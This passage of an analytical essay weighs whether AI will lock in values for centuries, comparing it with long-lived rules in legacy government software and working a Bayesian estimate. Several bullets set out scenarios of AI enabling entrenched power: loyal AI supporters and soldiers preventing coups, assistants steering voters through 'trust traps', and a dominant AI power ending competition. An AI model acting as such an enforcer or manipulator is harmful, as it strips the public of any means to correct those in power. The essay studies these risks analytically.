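Lock-in can also happen without a plan. A group might first secure only its own position and later begin to fix particular laws. MacAskill also describes a benign version, in which a country pauses AI development for a month to think, then decides it needs another. Jacob Watts pointed out in a reply to MacAskill's post that a government that entrenches itself wants the same thing throughout, whereas people who pause to think may change their minds about pausing.

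Each time the IRS postponed replacing its Individual Master File, programmers had more time to add rules to the old system, which made it harder to replace. But the agency's leaders wanted the old system gone, and nobody was using one extension to obtain the next, so the system had not reached escape velocity, though it might seem to have from outside.

This is *passive* persistence, in which a rule or system stays because removing it is expensive or risky. In *self-defending* persistence, someone uses their current power to make later removal harder. We can tell the two apart by what happens when reformers get more money and staff. They should be able to remove a passive system sooner, but the people protecting a self-defending one may resist more.

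A few of the legal cases involved some self-protection. The Australian department avoided a binding precedent, and Michigan's fraud fines gave officials a reason to leave the system alone. Yet neither practice lasted five years, and the British refusal to change the gender on pension records also ended eventually. In all three cases, people defended the rule and used the software as a tool, but they don't seem to have used it to make their own position steadily safer.

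GPT-4o came a little closer, because its own users campaigned to keep it, but they gained only six months.

AI can also produce passive persistence. *Ambiguity Collapse by LLMs* (2026) describes "interpretive lock-in", in which an early reading of an unclear concept becomes the default and people build their routines around it. For example, if the invented benefit office's language model treats a parent's gift as income, the office's forms and staff training may soon depend on that reading, though nobody set out to defend it. The record of old software is a good guide to this kind of problem.

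### Reasons to expect more or less lock-in from AI

Several differences between AI and old software could make lock-in more likely than the record suggests:

- The old rules depended on people who could resign, die or change their minds. MacAskill and Fin Moorhouse argue in *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) that a regime could secure permanent loyalty much more easily from AI supporters. The best reply is that rulers mostly fall for other reasons than old age. *AGI and Lock-in* cites an analysis by Anders Sandberg, who found that the average dictator would stay in power only four years longer without ageing. But loyal AI soldiers would also prevent coups, so this reply answers only part of the argument.
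- COBOL can't influence the voters who might demand a new rule. An AI assistant can. *AI Value Alignment for Evolving Social Norms* describes "trust traps", in which people keep using an assistant because it shares their values, even as both lose touch with present conditions. Against this, AI can also persuade people to give up old beliefs, and assistants from competing companies might pull them in different directions.
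- Countries might use AI to make promises that they can't take back, such as a treaty enforced by the military AI systems of both sides. No benefit agency could bind its successors like that. But each side would have to verify the other's AI systems, which would take much better methods of inspecting them than anyone has now.

Other differences make lock-in less likely:

- Suppliers replace AI models after a year or two, which gives people many more chances to change the values in them. The reply is that a new model can inherit the old values, just as Java programs inherited rules from COBOL.
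- AI makes embedded rules cheaper to find and rewrite. This mainly helps whoever controls the system, though, and a ruler could use the same tools to find and reverse reforms.
- Countries compete. Karnofsky, in *Weak point in “most important century”*, argues that technology could remove many past sources of change, including ageing and natural disasters, but seems less likely to remove attacks by other societies. The strongest reply, which Karnofsky also gives, is that the first country with very advanced AI might gain the equivalent of a lead of several centuries and end the competition.
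- Nobody yet knows how to give an AI system chosen values reliably, and a ruler can't preserve values that the AI never had. But if people fail at this and still build very powerful AI, the world may end up with values that nobody chose, and those could last too.

Competition matters most in deciding how to use the record. The old cases are a fair guide to how long an AI system's rules will last if courts, elections or rival countries can overrule the people who control it, but they are of very little use if one power can prevent all of that.

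### How much the record should change an estimate

Suppose a reader thinks there is a 10 per cent chance that AI will lock in some set of values for at least a thousand years, with 2 of those points for passive persistence and 8 for a power that defends its values. The reader can use Bayes' rule to take account of the record of old software, by multiplying the probability of each possibility by how probable it makes the evidence, then rescaling the results to add up to 100 per cent.

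Rules in old software often lasted for decades, but once people with authority wanted to change them, they usually succeeded within a few years. If passive persistence could hold values in place for a thousand years, we would expect more of these attempts to have failed. We will assume that the record is a quarter as likely in that case as it would be without lock-in. A future power that defends its values would have had no effect on benefit programs in 2005, so the record is just as likely if such a power will lock in its values as it is without lock-in.

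| Possibility | Before | Relative likelihood of the record | Product | After |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Passive lock-in | 2% | 0.25 | 0.5 | 0.5% |
| Defended lock-in | 8% | 1 | 8 | 8.1% |
| No lock-in | 90% | 1 | 90 | 91.4% |

The total chance of lock-in falls from 10 to about 8.6 per cent if the record is a quarter as likely under passive lock-in as without it. That ratio of 0.25 is a judgement, and another reader might give more weight to the decades of persistence. If the record were instead twice as likely under passive lock-in, the total would rise to 11.8 per cent. In both cases the estimate changes little, by less than two percentage points.

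With the original likelihoods, the total falls much more, from 10 to 4.3 per cent, for someone who began with the two figures reversed, at 8 per cent for passive lock-in and 2 per cent for defended lock-in. People who fear lock-in mainly because old code is hard to change should therefore worry less about the next thousand years, while those who fear a determined ruler have little reason to change their minds.

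The record is more useful for predictions about the next decade. Suppose someone thinks there is a 30 per cent chance that governments will commonly take more than a year to change rules in their AI systems after deciding to do so. If delays like Colorado's are twice as likely when embedded rules of all kinds are slow to change as when they are not, the odds rise from 3:7 to 6:7, and the probability rises to 46 per cent. A few years of records showing when governments decided to change their AI systems and when they made the changes would test that prediction directly.
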